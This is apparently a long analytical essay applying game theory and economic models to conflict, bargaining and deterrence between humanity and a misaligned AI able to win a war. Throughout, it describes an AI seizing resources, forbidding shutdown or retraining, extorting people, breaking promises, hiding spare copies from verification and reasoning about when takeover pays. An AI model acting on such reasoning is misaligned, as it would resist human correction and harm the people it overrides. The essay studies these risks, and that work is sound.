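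There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded for centuries have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases each side had something the other could not easily replace, which may not be true of humans and a superintelligence.

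### Comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could have reason to hire people even if it does every job better than they do. Their argument rests on comparative advantage, the idea that hiring someone less skilled can be worthwhile if your own time is valuable enough. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need a full hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would lose the lawyer $500 in fees, so she hires the accountant.

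They apply this to an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Suppose one chip finds 100 primes an hour. Repairing a server with a robot would take two chip-hours, enough to find 200 primes. A human technician will do the repair in return for a vaccine formula that the AI can work out in half a chip-hour, enough to find 50 primes. The AI gains 150 primes by hiring her, even though it is better at repairs than she is. If it became ten times better at finding primes but no faster at repairs, it would gain 1,500.

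The example works because the AI is short of computing time, and people do not need advanced chips to live. If it were short of energy instead, it could gain by cutting people off. Suppose the technician needs 50 kilowatt-hours a day for her food, housing and transport, and the robot could do her day's work with 5. Cutting her off would save the AI 45 kilowatt-hours a day. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a more capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors, in which case computing might become the scarce resource again.

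### When people use more than they produce

Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by trading if each keeps what it owns, but not that the stronger one will prefer trading to taking what the weaker one owns. Suppose people produce goods worth 5 units a year to the AI, while living on land and energy that the AI could use to make goods worth 8. The AI would gain 3 more units a year by taking the land and energy than by trading.

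Thompson's third case fails in the same way if the AI can replace people. In the example, the AI's income falls to 2 after it steals everything, because people no longer mine much zinc. If robots could mine zinc worth 7 every period, the AI would get 10 at once and 7 each period afterwards. That is better than taxing people for 6, however patient the AI is. Thompson answers that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than mining. This is the comparative advantage argument again, and it depends on the same conditions.

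He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for instance by polluting, and suggests that people could bribe it to stop. But an AI that supplies all its own needs may not want anything people have. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI might trade with people only for their land or chips, but that trade ends once the AI owns everything it wants to buy. After that, only human work can keep the trade going.

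### Why patience can favour either peace or war

Thompson finds that a patient AI leaves people alive and productive, while Saklakov finds that it attacks them. They disagree because they make different assumptions about what people do for the AI. In Saklakov's model, people can only switch the AI off, and its reward for each step is the same whether they are alive or dead. An AI that cares more about the future therefore has more reason to get rid of them. In Thompson's model, people produce something in every period, and in the cases without sanctions they cannot hurt the AI. The more this AI cares about the future, the more it loses by ruining them.

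Real people might do both. Suppose the AI earns 1 unit per step by itself and living people add another 0.1. A takeover would end that 0.1 but cause no other losses.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of peace | Value of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 110 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 1,100 | 999 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 100 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 550 | 999 |

If people cannot shut the AI down, peace is worth 11 units more than takeover to the less patient AI and 101 units more to the more patient one. With a 0.1 per cent chance of shutdown, the less patient AI still slightly prefers peace, but the more patient one would rather take over. To make peace worth as much to the more patient AI as it would be without that risk, people would have to give it almost one more unit per step, nearly doubling its income.

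Thompson warns that training AIs to care only about the short term might backfire, because such an AI would take what it could and ignore the damage. His warning applies to an AI that profits from people and has nothing to fear from them. If people remain dangerous to an AI and contribute little to its income, a short-sighted AI is safer to live with than a far-sighted one.

### Threats to destroy what the AI wants

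People with little to sell could still try to make war more destructive. Retreating armies have long burned their own crops so that the enemy could not eat them, a strategy called scorched earth. Salib and Goldstein think that humans could do this with less harm to themselves than an army can, because people and AIs value different things. Burning crops starves both sides, but the emergency system mentioned earlier would cripple the production of advanced AI chips, which people could live without.

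The deterrent system would not have to work every time. Suppose the AI is certain to win a war, and the war would destroy nothing unless the system worked. If the system has a 50 per cent chance of destroying 30 per cent of what the AI wants, the AI expects to lose 15 per cent by fighting. People could then get a share of up to 15 per cent in a peaceful deal, whereas without the system they could get nothing.

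The system would have to act after people had lost control of the factories. Salib and Goldstein compare it to Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch nuclear weapons even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Like Kahn's doomsday machine, a dead man's switch of this kind would act without anyone deciding to use it, but it has several other problems.

- The AI has to know that the switch exists, or it will not be deterred, but it must not learn how to disable it. An AI capable of defeating humanity would probably be good at finding such things.
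- Destroyed factories can be rebuilt. If the system halved the AI's reward for ten steps after a takeover, the AI would lose just under 5 steps' worth of reward. In the previous section's example, an AI with a 0.1 per cent chance of shutdown per step would attack if it lost less than 8, so this threat would not stop it.
- The switch could go off by accident, or a small group could seize it and use it for blackmail.
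- The AI might treat the building of the switch as a crossing of its red line, and strike before the switch was ready.

The last of these problems is the most serious in the running example, where the AI already forbids attempts to shut it down. A switch that people had installed before the AI became powerful would avoid this problem, if the switch survived.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory doubt that any threat would deter an AI outside human control. They point out that deterrence needs an opponent who notices threats, weighs them and changes course to avoid punishment, and they think such an AI is unlikely to have those incentives. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computers and energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might have no effect on it.

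This argument claims that the AI would understand a threat and that humans could threaten something that matters to it. The second claim is much stronger than the first. An AI that plans well enough to escape human control can presumably also work out what a war would do to its plans. Thompson makes this point when he says that even an AI with strange goals will choose the most efficient way to reach them. But even if the AI understands threats, people may not be able to do anything to it that matters. A switch would deter it only if using the switch would destroy something the AI could not quickly replace.

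Generous and colleagues recommend closer monitoring, prepared response teams and more secrecy. They compare publicly discussing how to stop a dangerous AI to handing an enemy the war plans, because companies train AI models on those discussions. Secrecy suits a system meant to win a war, but people who wanted to deter an AI would have to reveal at least part of what they could do.

### Is a settlement likely?

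Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI company Mechanize, thinks that misaligned AIs would probably reach a settlement with humanity. He defended this view in the discussion of Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a post sharing the philosopher Leonard Dung's paper of the same name. Barnett argues that social scientists generally explain peace by the fact that war is riskier and more wasteful than trade, without assuming that the parties care about each other. Economists' models routinely treat strangers, companies and countries as having entirely separate goals, yet rarely predict war as the normal state of affairs.

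He adds that most people expect genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, to trade with ordinary humans even after becoming far more powerful. If conflict depends on what each side would lose by fighting, he sees no reason to expect anything different from an AI. He would also accept a world in which humans lived well but received less than 1 per cent of all income, and he thinks something like this is the most likely result.

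Dung replies that a single, well-coordinated agent with enough power and no concern for anyone else would probably try to take control. Barnett's examples mostly involve groups that are divided, or that have at least some sympathy for others. Barnett thinks AIs might be divided too, and that many of them would have a stake in preventing a takeover.

Wei Dai, another participant, offers three reasons why bargaining might fail. The first is that the two sides could disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of winning, people think they have a 50 per cent chance, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. The AI would then want at least 79 per cent of the resources to keep the peace and people would want at least 40, which adds up to more than there is. Barnett answers that people misjudge one another as well, but most countries are at peace most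 of the time. Dai thinks people have at least had past human wars to learn from, while there has never been a war with an AI.

His second reason is that people could not be sure the AI would keep the peace once it was stronger still. The third is that people would consume far more than they produced. Societies have often killed or dispossessed such groups, he says, and he gives the example of landlords after communist revolutions. Another exchange between the two men partly inspired *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

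A different reply is that a settlement is likely but could give people very little. No party accepts a deal that is worse than what it could get without one, so an AI that could exterminate humanity would never give people more than it would lose by exterminating them. This is the limit in the last row of the bargaining table, plus the value of whatever people would have produced for the AI. If people produce little and cannot destroy much, their share could be too small to live on.

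The same reply estimates that people would take up more than 5 per cent of the world's land if everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre. That is slightly too high. At that density, 8.2 billion people would need 6.3 million square kilometres, or about 4 per cent of the world's 149 million. This exceeds 5 per cent only as a share of habitable land. People currently use about a third of all land for farming, and it would take many years to get by with much less.

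Even 4 per cent of the land is a larger share than the 1 or 2 per cent that people could get from an AI that would win 99 per cent of the time and lose little by fighting, but the two percentages measure different things. An AI that mainly wanted chips and electricity might put little value on farmland, so 4 per cent of the land might be a much smaller fraction of what it cared about. People would do best in a settlement if the AI hardly wanted the things they needed most.

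### Why the AI might not keep its promises

Any settlement also requires the AI to keep honouring it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would not in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies their book. They discuss a young AI that people could still shut down. It promises that if people let it grow into a superintelligence, it will use a large share of the universe's resources to build a future they would like.

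Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the AI to value promises for their own sake. People sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them, and the usual explanation is that early humans dealt with the same partners repeatedly. Evolution could produce an instinctive dislike of cheating more easily than a careful calculation of reputation. AI training works differently and is unlikely to produce the same instinct. Even humans often break their word when they are much stronger than the other side, as European settlers did when they broke treaties with Native American peoples who could no longer resist.

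Yudkowsky and Soares also see no practical reason for the AI to keep its word, since nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking it. Even if the young AI could bind its later self, people couldn't tell an AI that had done so from one that was lying or mistaken about itself. They compare this to buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing, you should pay $8,000 only if you are more than 80 per cent sure that the car works. But a dealer who knows you can't tell the difference will bring out the broken cars.

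Two superintelligences might avoid the problem by reading each other's code, as the programs in the truce game did. People cannot read an AI well enough to do this, and they could not be sure that any tools the AI offered them for it worked as claimed. *If Anyone Builds It* allows that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if their developers trained them to talk like honourable humans. But a weaker AI may be unable to bind the stronger AI it becomes, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

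The argument is strongest against a deal like this one, in which people give up everything at the start and the AI does its part later. It has less force against a series of small exchanges, or against Thompson's arrangement, in which the AI does its part first. In those cases the AI keeps dealing honestly because it wants the next delivery, so people don't have to trust its character, but they do have to keep producing something it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence would not want anything from people, so their conclusion, like those of the economic models, depends on the value of human output.

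### Extortion

So far the AI has demanded only that people not endanger it, but it could also use threats to demand things unrelated to harmful conduct. An AI that can punish a company for building a rival can also punish it for refusing to hand over its chips, and a government that would give up one dangerous project to avoid destruction might give up half its electricity for the same reason. These demands would be extortion, which means threatening to harm someone unless they hand over something the threatener has no claim to. The bargaining range includes such demands, because an AI that is certain to win could demand nearly everything and still leave people better off than a war would.

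Extortion can also work without the threat of a final war. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson found that when two players meet repeatedly, one can adopt a rule that forces an unequal split, whatever the other does.

The truce game over data centres shows how this works. In each round, both sides get 3 if they keep the truce and 1 if they both raid, and a lone raider gets 5 while its victim gets nothing. Suppose the AI follows this rule:

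- if both sides kept the truce in the last round, it keeps the truce again with a probability of 11/13;
- if only humans raided, it keeps the truce with a probability of 1/2;
- if only the AI raided, it keeps the truce with a probability of 7/26;
- if both raided, it raids again.

If humans always raid, both sides average 1 unit per round. Both averages rise as humans keep the truce more often, but over many rounds the AI's gain above 1 is always three times that of humans. Humans do best by always keeping the truce, although the AI will then raid them in 4 rounds out of 11. The AI averages 3.73 units per round and humans 1.91, whereas each would average 3 if both always kept the truce.

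Press and Dyson noted that a victim who understands what is happening can refuse to go along. If humans raided every time, they would lose 0.91 units a round, but the AI would lose 2.73. Humans might accept that loss to force a fairer rule. In the running case, though, the AI could respond to refusal with war, so refusing would help only if the AI valued peaceful raiding more than conquest.

The AI can also extort only so much before people stop obeying. In the earlier example, the threat deterred the company only if the company had more than 75 units to lose. Peace was worth 100 units to the company, so if the AI took 30 of them, the company would have only 70 left to lose and would build the rival.

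## How a shift in power undoes the agreement

The terms of a settlement depend on how strong each side is when they agree to it. If the AI grows stronger afterwards, it can demand better terms, and humans who see this coming may prefer to fight while they still have a chance. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war of this kind.

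### Fighting now or giving way later

The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such wars can happen even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. His argument is easiest to follow before the running case begins, when the AI could still lose.

Suppose humans and the AI divide one unit of resources each period, and both have a discount factor of δ. If they go to war, the winner takes everything from then on, and the war lowers each side's expected income by c each period. The AI wins with probability p1 if the war happens now and with a higher probability, p2, if it happens later.

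If humans wait, the most the AI can give them in the first period is the whole unit. After that the AI is stronger, and it has to leave them only what they could expect from a war, which is 1 − p2 − c per period. Humans therefore fight now if

(1 − p1 − c) / (1 − δ) > 1 + δ(1 − p2 − c) / (1 − δ).

Suppose δ is 0.9, c is 0.05, and the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 95 per cent. Fighting now is worth 4.5 units to humans and waiting is worth 1, so they fight. The inequality simplifies to δ × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − δ). With the same δ and c, humans would fight if they expected the AI's chance to rise from 50 per cent to more than about 56 per cent.

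Both sides would do better with a deal in which the AI gave humans everything in the first period and 39 per cent from then on. Humans would get as much as they expect from fighting, and the AI would get about 5.5 units, compared with 4.5 from a war. But once its chance of winning reached 95 per cent, the AI could get 90 per cent of the resources by fighting, so it would have no reason to accept 61 per cent. Humans know this, so they turn the deal down.

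Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lists four conditions required for bargaining to fail in this way: neither side can bind itself to a future division, either side can fight to secure its expected share for good, fighting destroys something, and the balance of power changes. The calculation above also assumes that humans act as a single player who knows both probabilities and can slow the AI down only by going to war. Real governments would disagree about the probabilities, and one might attack alone.

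Who sets the terms matters less. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no form of negotiation can keep the peace if the shift is large enough compared with the losses from war. If humans made all the demands in the example, they could get at most 10 per cent of the resources after the shift, because the AI would rather fight than leave them more. Waiting would then be worth 1.9 units, still far less than 4.5.

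### Why the AI's threat does not stop them

A threat deters people by putting at risk what they would keep if they complied. In this example, humans expect to keep almost nothing after the first period, so to deter them the AI would have to make war eight times as damaging, raising c from 0.05 to 0.4.

Fearon stresses that the weakening side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. He gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had then conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil. An AI could therefore sincerely promise never to attack anyone and still provoke a war, if people thought it would later use its strength to take their electricity and land through negotiation.

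The model may exaggerate how ready people would be to fight, because it assigns zero value both to dying in a war and to living under an AI that has taken everything else. Suppose instead that people value staying alive in every period, on top of their resources, and that they die if they lose the war. In the example, they would then prefer to wait only if survival were worth at least 0.7 units per period. People who expected a tolerable life under the AI might well value survival that highly, but those who expected it to kill them eventually would not.

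### What the AI gains by waiting

The growing AI has the opposite interest. It can expect 4.5 units if it fights at once, but it gets 9 if it gives humans everything for one period and then demands everything for itself, because by then humans have nothing to gain by fighting. Until its strength has grown, the AI wants peace more than humans do and should be willing to make concessions for it.

An AI that means to treat people fairly would therefore behave the same at this stage as one that means to dispossess them. The best evidence of an AI's intentions would come from times when it could already have profited by breaking its word and did not.

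When the running case begins, the AI is already certain to win a war, and humans can no longer gain by fighting. If the AI grows stronger still, humans get worse terms. For example, if better weapons cut what the AI would lose in a war from 20 per cent of all resources to 1 per cent, it can cut the human share to 1 per cent as well. The peace continues, but people may not be able to live on that share.

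Humans may also be the side catching up. Suppose the AI is sure to win a war today, but people are about to finish a rival system that would give them some chance of winning a later one. With δ at 0.9 and c at 0.05, the AI can get 9.5 units by attacking at once. Even if it sets the terms of any later peace, it does better by attacking now than by waiting if the rival would raise humanity's chance of winning above about 11 per cent. If war instead lowered each side's income by 0.2 per period, the AI would attack only if that chance exceeded 42 per cent.

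This gives an AI with no wish to harm anyone a reason to forbid rivals. If the ban works, it removes the AI's motive for a preventive attack. But it also keeps people from gaining the strength they would need to resist worse terms as the AI improves.

### Sudden jumps and slow growth

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that commitment problems are more likely between humans and AIs than between states, because AI capabilities can grow so fast. AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and companies have a financial incentive to keep supplying both. Some abilities also appear abruptly. Goldstein cites 2022 research in which language models trained with more computing power could do tasks that smaller models could not do at all. AI systems that help design better AI systems could make progress faster still, since each improvement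 would speed up the next.

A rapid shift gives the weakening side less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an agreement, and a sudden shift gives it even less. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from developing a weapon that would have changed the balance of power.

In this example, whether there is a war depends heavily on how fast the AI's chance of winning rises. If it still rises from 50 to 95 per cent, but by one percentage point per period, humans lose so little by waiting one more period that the AI can compensate them. It gives them 54 per cent of the resources in the first period, slightly less in the next, and so on for 45 periods. With a discount factor of 0.9, humans don't fight as long as the AI's chance rises by no more than about 6 points in the first period. More patient humans, with a discount factor of 0.99, would fight if it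 rose by much more than half a point.

Slow growth prevents the war, but humans have nothing at the end of the 45 periods. They accept this only because, in the model, they value the distant future so little. A government that planned for its citizens' grandchildren would be closer to the patient case.

Powell shows that a shift in power leads to war only if it is large enough relative to the damage the war would do. If both sides are patient, humans make the offers as the weakening side, and a war would permanently destroy 20 per cent of the resources, humans fight only if the AI's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half the resources, no jump is large enough to make humans fight.

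He also treats the advantage of striking first as a sudden shift in power, because a side that decides to negotiate gives the other side the chance to strike. With the same 20 per cent loss, patient sides cannot keep the peace if attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points and being attacked first lowers it by the same amount. An AI's cyberweapons might give it such an advantage, for example if they could disable an air force only while its commanders suspected nothing.

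Goldstein mainly proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. The calculation supports the first limit, though the safe rate of growth depends on how patient people are. People would have to impose both limits early, because the AI in the running case already forbids them to alter it. Like his article with Salib, Goldstein's analysis does not cover AIs vastly stronger than people.

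He also suggests more trade, since a growing power that profits from the existing arrangement has less reason to renegotiate it. Because democracies almost never fight one another, he also proposes bringing AIs into existing democracies or founding a democratic AI state. The evidence for peace between democracies comes entirely from human states. If democracies avoid war because their voters would suffer in one, a state of AI systems with backup copies might behave differently.

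### Bargains that change the balance

Humans and an AI would bargain over some things that are themselves sources of power. Goldstein gives two examples, the AI's right to improve itself and an off-switch. If humans get the off-switch, the AI becomes weaker and can expect them to use their stronger position in the next dispute. He sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it brings a limited shift in power. That seems too pessimistic, since a small enough shift need not cause a war.

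Chips present the same difficulty. Baliga and Sjöström call it Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders with cash. In a version of their example, the AI holds 10 per cent of the world's chips, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the chips in a war. The AI's chance of winning is 50 per cent plus 0.4 points for every 1 per cent of the chips it holds, so it is now 54 per cent. After subtracting its losses, the AI expects a war to give it the equivalent of 44 per cent of the chips. Humans would give up as much as 64 per cent to avoid one.

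The two sides could easily agree if chips had no military use. But an AI that received 44 per cent of the chips would have a 67.6 per cent chance of winning a war. It could expect 57.6 per cent from fighting, which is more than it had received, so it would ask for more. It would not be satisfied until it had two thirds, which is more than humans would give, so humans would do better to fight at the start.

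Baliga and Sjöström find that the agreement can survive if the AI can bind itself for short periods. Humans can then hand over the chips in small batches, and the AI keeps the peace each time because it is waiting for the next batch. This works only if each batch changes the balance of power slightly, so it would fail if a single concession, such as removing an off-switch, changed the balance all at once.

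### When helping humans is a form of insurance

People would be safer if a growing AI continued to need them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies when such dependence leads AI systems to help people, and how it can end. In its model of natural selection, some kinds of AI system leave more copies than others, and no AI plans ahead or bargains.

In the model, a lineage is a family of AI systems that share software and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, a system either helps humans or looks after itself. Helping uses a fraction k of the resources the system could have spent on making copies. Helping may benefit humanity, and a thriving humanity may be good for AI, but lineages that never helped benefit too. In normal times, the selfish lineages therefore grow faster.

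Shared failures can reverse this. With probability p in each cycle, a shared failure such as a software fault or a power shortage disables every system in a lineage at once. Humans then restore some of them and try to choose the helpful ones. They restore a helpful system with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they choose. The lineage can also restore itself, with a capacity h times that of humans.

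Selection favours the lineage that grows fastest over many cycles, including the bad ones. Its systems help humans in a share f of cases, where

f = p/k − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1).

If the formula gives a number below 0, f is 0, and if it gives a number above 1, f is 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance against a failure. The second subtracts what selfish systems get from human mistakes, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

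If failures happen in 2 per cent of cycles, helping takes 10 per cent of a system's resources, humans never choose wrongly and the lineage cannot restore itself, the formula gives 20 per cent. Over 50 cycles with one failure, a lineage that never helps disappears in the failure. One that always helps survives intact but gives up 10 per cent of its growth in each of the other 49 cycles. A lineage that helps a fifth of the time shrinks to a fifth of its size in the failure but gives up only 2 per cent of its growth in each of the other cycles, so it ends up about 13 times as large as the lineage that always helps.

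Helping survives only if humans choose accurately enough and the AI is not too good at restoring itself. The two thresholds are

s > [(1 − p)k(1 + h) + p] / [(1 − p)k + 2p]

and

h < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)k] − (1 − s).

With the same numbers, the lineage helps only if humans choose correctly more than 85.5 per cent of the time, even when it depends on them completely. Even if humans never make a mistake, the lineage stops helping once its own capacity reaches about 20 per cent of theirs, so an AI can stop helping long before it can do without people.

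Humans could do better by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times, for example with extra chips. If the reward is worth a fraction B of what a system normally earns, lineages always help once (2s − 1) × B is at least k. With 90 per cent accuracy (s = 0.9) and k at 10 per cent, a reward of 12.5 per cent of normal earnings would be enough.

### How the incentive fades

Lo and Zhao find three ways this incentive can disappear. One is that a lineage may invest in restoring itself. If humans are perfectly accurate and k is 10 per cent, each unit of resources spent on helping brings ten units of human restoration capacity. Once a unit spent on backup systems brings more than ten, selection favours lineages that invest in backups instead of helping, and helpfulness drops abruptly to zero.

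The AI population may also outgrow its human helpers. If a fixed number of engineers must restore more and more systems, less help is available for each one, and each system's own capacity matters more. Helping can then die out even if neither the technology nor the engineers' judgement has changed.

Finally, humans may stop choosing carefully. Checking which systems have been helpful takes effort, but everyone benefits from it, including people who don't check. In the model, people who check have fewer descendants than people who don't, so checking dies out unless those who do it keep enough of the benefit for themselves. This is the least realistic of the three, because people can set up an inspection agency within a few years and pay for it through taxes. Still, checking could also stop if each government hoped another would do it.

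Even if AI systems go on helping, they may not help enough. Let G be the benefit to human population growth from helpful AI activity and D the harm from selfish activity, each per unit of exposure to AI. Let n be the rate at which humanity would grow without AI, and E the highest exposure it could reach. As AI becomes very common, humanity survives only if the share of helpful activity is above

(D − n/E) / (G + D).

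If G and D are both 1 and n/E is 0.2, the required share is 40 per cent. In the earlier example, selection produced a share of at most 20 per cent, so humanity would die out even though AI systems still helped it a fifth of the time. This holds if the AI population can outgrow humanity without human help.

In the model, AI systems that cannot restore themselves at all cannot drive humanity to extinction, because as people become fewer, they restore fewer systems after each failure, and the harm falls. When AI systems have an intermediate ability to restore themselves, the outcome can depend on chance. Humanity reached safety within ten human generations in 52 per cent of one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions. In those runs, more frequent early failures held the AI population back while the human population, and its capacity to restore AI systems, grew.

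Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of p, k or h. The model also fits the running case imperfectly. A single AI that controlled all its copies might face no competing lineages, so selection would have little effect. But an AI that plans could reach the same conclusion by reasoning and drop its human helpers as soon as it expected to manage without them. An AI able to win a war against humanity has probably already passed the 20 per cent mark.

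### Whether the stronger side can bind itself

A growing power sometimes gains by limiting its own strength. In the first example, humans attacked because the AI's chance of winning was about to reach 95 per cent. If the AI could hold that chance at 56 per cent, humans would not attack, and the AI would get about 5.5 units instead of 4.5. Fearon makes the same point about states, which could in principle give up part of their new strength to avoid an attack.

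States competing to build advanced AI face the same difficulty with one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that this difficulty adds to a significant risk of war before one of them builds a superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what the United States could do about this difficulty if AI were about to give it overwhelming power. The United States would have to convince its rivals that it would not use that power to destroy them as independent states. An AI that is sure to win a war would have to convince humanity of much the same thing.

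The simplest method is to make a public pledge that would be damaging to break. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state keeps such a pledge only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from conquest. In an earlier example, an AI that could raise its income by a tenth through conquest gained 8.9 units if it lost nothing in the war itself, so breaking the pledge would have to lose it at least that much. Concern for reputation might not be enough to make even the United States keep a pledge, because American voters may not mind if their government breaks a promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to punish it. An AI has no voters, but other AIs might refuse to deal with it afterwards.

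The AI cannot prove its goodwill by giving something up in advance, such as a tenth of its chips. An AI that planned to conquer everyone would make the same concession, because it would have even more to gain from preventing an early attack and could take the chips back later.

Several of Patell and Guest's proposals work through institutions. The United States could appoint officials known for restraint, or require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. These measures rely on different people having to agree, and an AI made up of identical copies has no equivalent. It could give a veto to humans or to a separately trained AI, but the veto would do little to restrain the AI if it could override it.

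Other proposals rely on machinery, and some of these suit an AI better:

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. That country could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. An AI could likewise run part of itself in data centres that humans guard. The chips would have to be worth more to it than conquest, and it would have to be unable to seize or replace them.
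- **Automatic degradation.** A device could shut down a country's military data centres if it detected that the country had struck first. An AI could build such a device into its own hardware. A false alarm might then cripple an innocent AI, and some people would have a reason to cause one.
- **Weapons that work only in defence.** These might fire only after an attack, or switch themselves off on crossing a border. An AI could limit its drones in this way, but the limits would not apply to its other abilities, such as breaking into computers or designing new weapons.

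All of these depend on verification. Other countries would need to know that the American systems they could see were harmless, and that there were no others. Verifying a superintelligence would be even harder. Hidden spare copies make an AI less afraid of human attacks, and so less likely to strike first, but they also make it impossible for people to confirm that the AI has bound every copy of itself.

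Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure that the United States would gain overwhelming power or want to use it. A modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. In the running case, people already know that the AI can win, so only its intentions are in doubt. They also can't threaten a preventive war they are certain to lose, so the AI has little reason to reassure them. It would have had the best reason to bind itself earlier, when people could still stop it.

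### Successors and changing goals

An AI that bound itself successfully might still build another AI that was not bound. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system helps build a successor only if the successor will follow the same rule. If every system obeyed, the restraint would pass from one generation to the next indefinitely.

They doubt that anyone could make this rule work, because developers cannot yet reliably control how even one system behaves. A working rule would also be dangerous, because it would keep people from correcting a mistake in a system's goals and could make a bad principle permanent. In the running case, people have already lost the power to correct the AI, so they would give up less by accepting such a rule.

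A misaligned AI would have its own reasons to ensure that its successors shared its goals. That would protect people only if leaving them alone was one of those goals. If the AI keeps the peace because war would damage chip factories it needs, a successor with the same goals and better factories may decide differently. People would then need the successor to inherit the AI's commitment to peace as well as its goals.

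The AI's goals may also change. Patell and Guest model this by giving a peaceful state some chance of becoming aggressive once it has overwhelming power. Its rival holds back only if that chance is no greater than what the rival would lose in a preventive war divided by what it would lose if conquered. If humans would lose 10 units in a preventive war and 100 if conquered, they will tolerate up to a 10 per cent chance that the AI turns on them. Suppose each new version of the AI has a 2 per cent chance of being hostile. The chance that at least one is hostile is 9.6 per cent over five versions and 11.4 per cent over six, so people who could still fight would have reason to do so before the sixth. If a new version appeared every year, the peace would last about five years.

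Goals could drift without any sudden change. Lo and Zhao simulate what happens when people who have been favouring helpful systems lose control over which systems multiply. With 50 AI cycles per human generation, the systems still helped at least 87 per cent of the time on average after one generation. Selection eventually reduced this to between 20 and 48 per cent, depending on the conditions, but typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. In one case the final level was 20 per cent, below the 33 per cent humanity needed to survive.

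## How mistakes and hidden information lead to retaliation

Peace can end because one side misreads the other, even if neither wants to break it. The harm depends on how the side that feels injured responds and whether its response lets the two sides correct the mistake.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, with 14 and 63 entries. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) points out that players in those tournaments couldn't make a move by mistake, which hid a weakness of the strategy.

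The payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's game are a thousand times those that *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* gives as the most common in the literature. Attacks in their game are final, so suppose instead that each side can only raid the other's data centres, and that both survive to face the same choice every month. Peace brings each side 3,000, mutual raids bring each 1,000, and a lone raider gets 5,000 while its victim gets nothing. Both sides follow tit-for-tat, and in March a faulty program launches a raid that the AI did not intend.

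| Month | AI | Government |
|---|---|---|
| March | Raids by mistake | Keeps the peace |
| April | Keeps the peace | Raids |
| May | Raids | Keeps the peace |
| June | Keeps the peace | Raids |

Each side copies the other's last move, so they take turns raiding until one of them makes another mistake. If the side due to raid mistakenly holds back, peace returns. If the other side mistakenly raids, both raid every month until the next mistake.

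Over a long period, the two sides spend a quarter of their time at peace, a quarter raiding each other at once, and half taking turns as the only raider. The four outcomes are equally common, so each side averages (3,000 + 1,000 + 5,000 + 0) / 4, or 2,250. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would do just as well.

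Making mistakes rarer does not raise this average, because it delays the mistakes that end feuds as much as those that start them. The only benefit is a longer first period of peace. If each side errs in 1 per cent of months, the first feud starts after about 50 months on average.

### How much to forgive

A rule called generous tit-for-tat ends most feuds early by leaving some raids unanswered, at random. The share of raids it forgives, q, cannot be too high, or the other side will raid on purpose. A side that raids once and then behaves gains 2,000 in the month of the raid. If the other side answers, it loses 3,000 in the next month, because it gets nothing instead of its peace payoff. The chance of an answer is 1 − q, so the raid does not pay if

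2,000 ≤ (1 − q) × 3,000.

The rule can therefore forgive at most one third of raids. This limit also discourages a side from raiding every month, since that would average 1,000 + 4,000q, which is more than 3,000 only if q is above one half. The calculation gives next month's payoff the same weight as this month's. Deterring a less patient raider would require forgiving a smaller share of raids. Frozen Evolution, an online textbook of evolutionary biology, gives a similar figure of 30 per cent for a version that Nowak and Sigmund studied in 1992.

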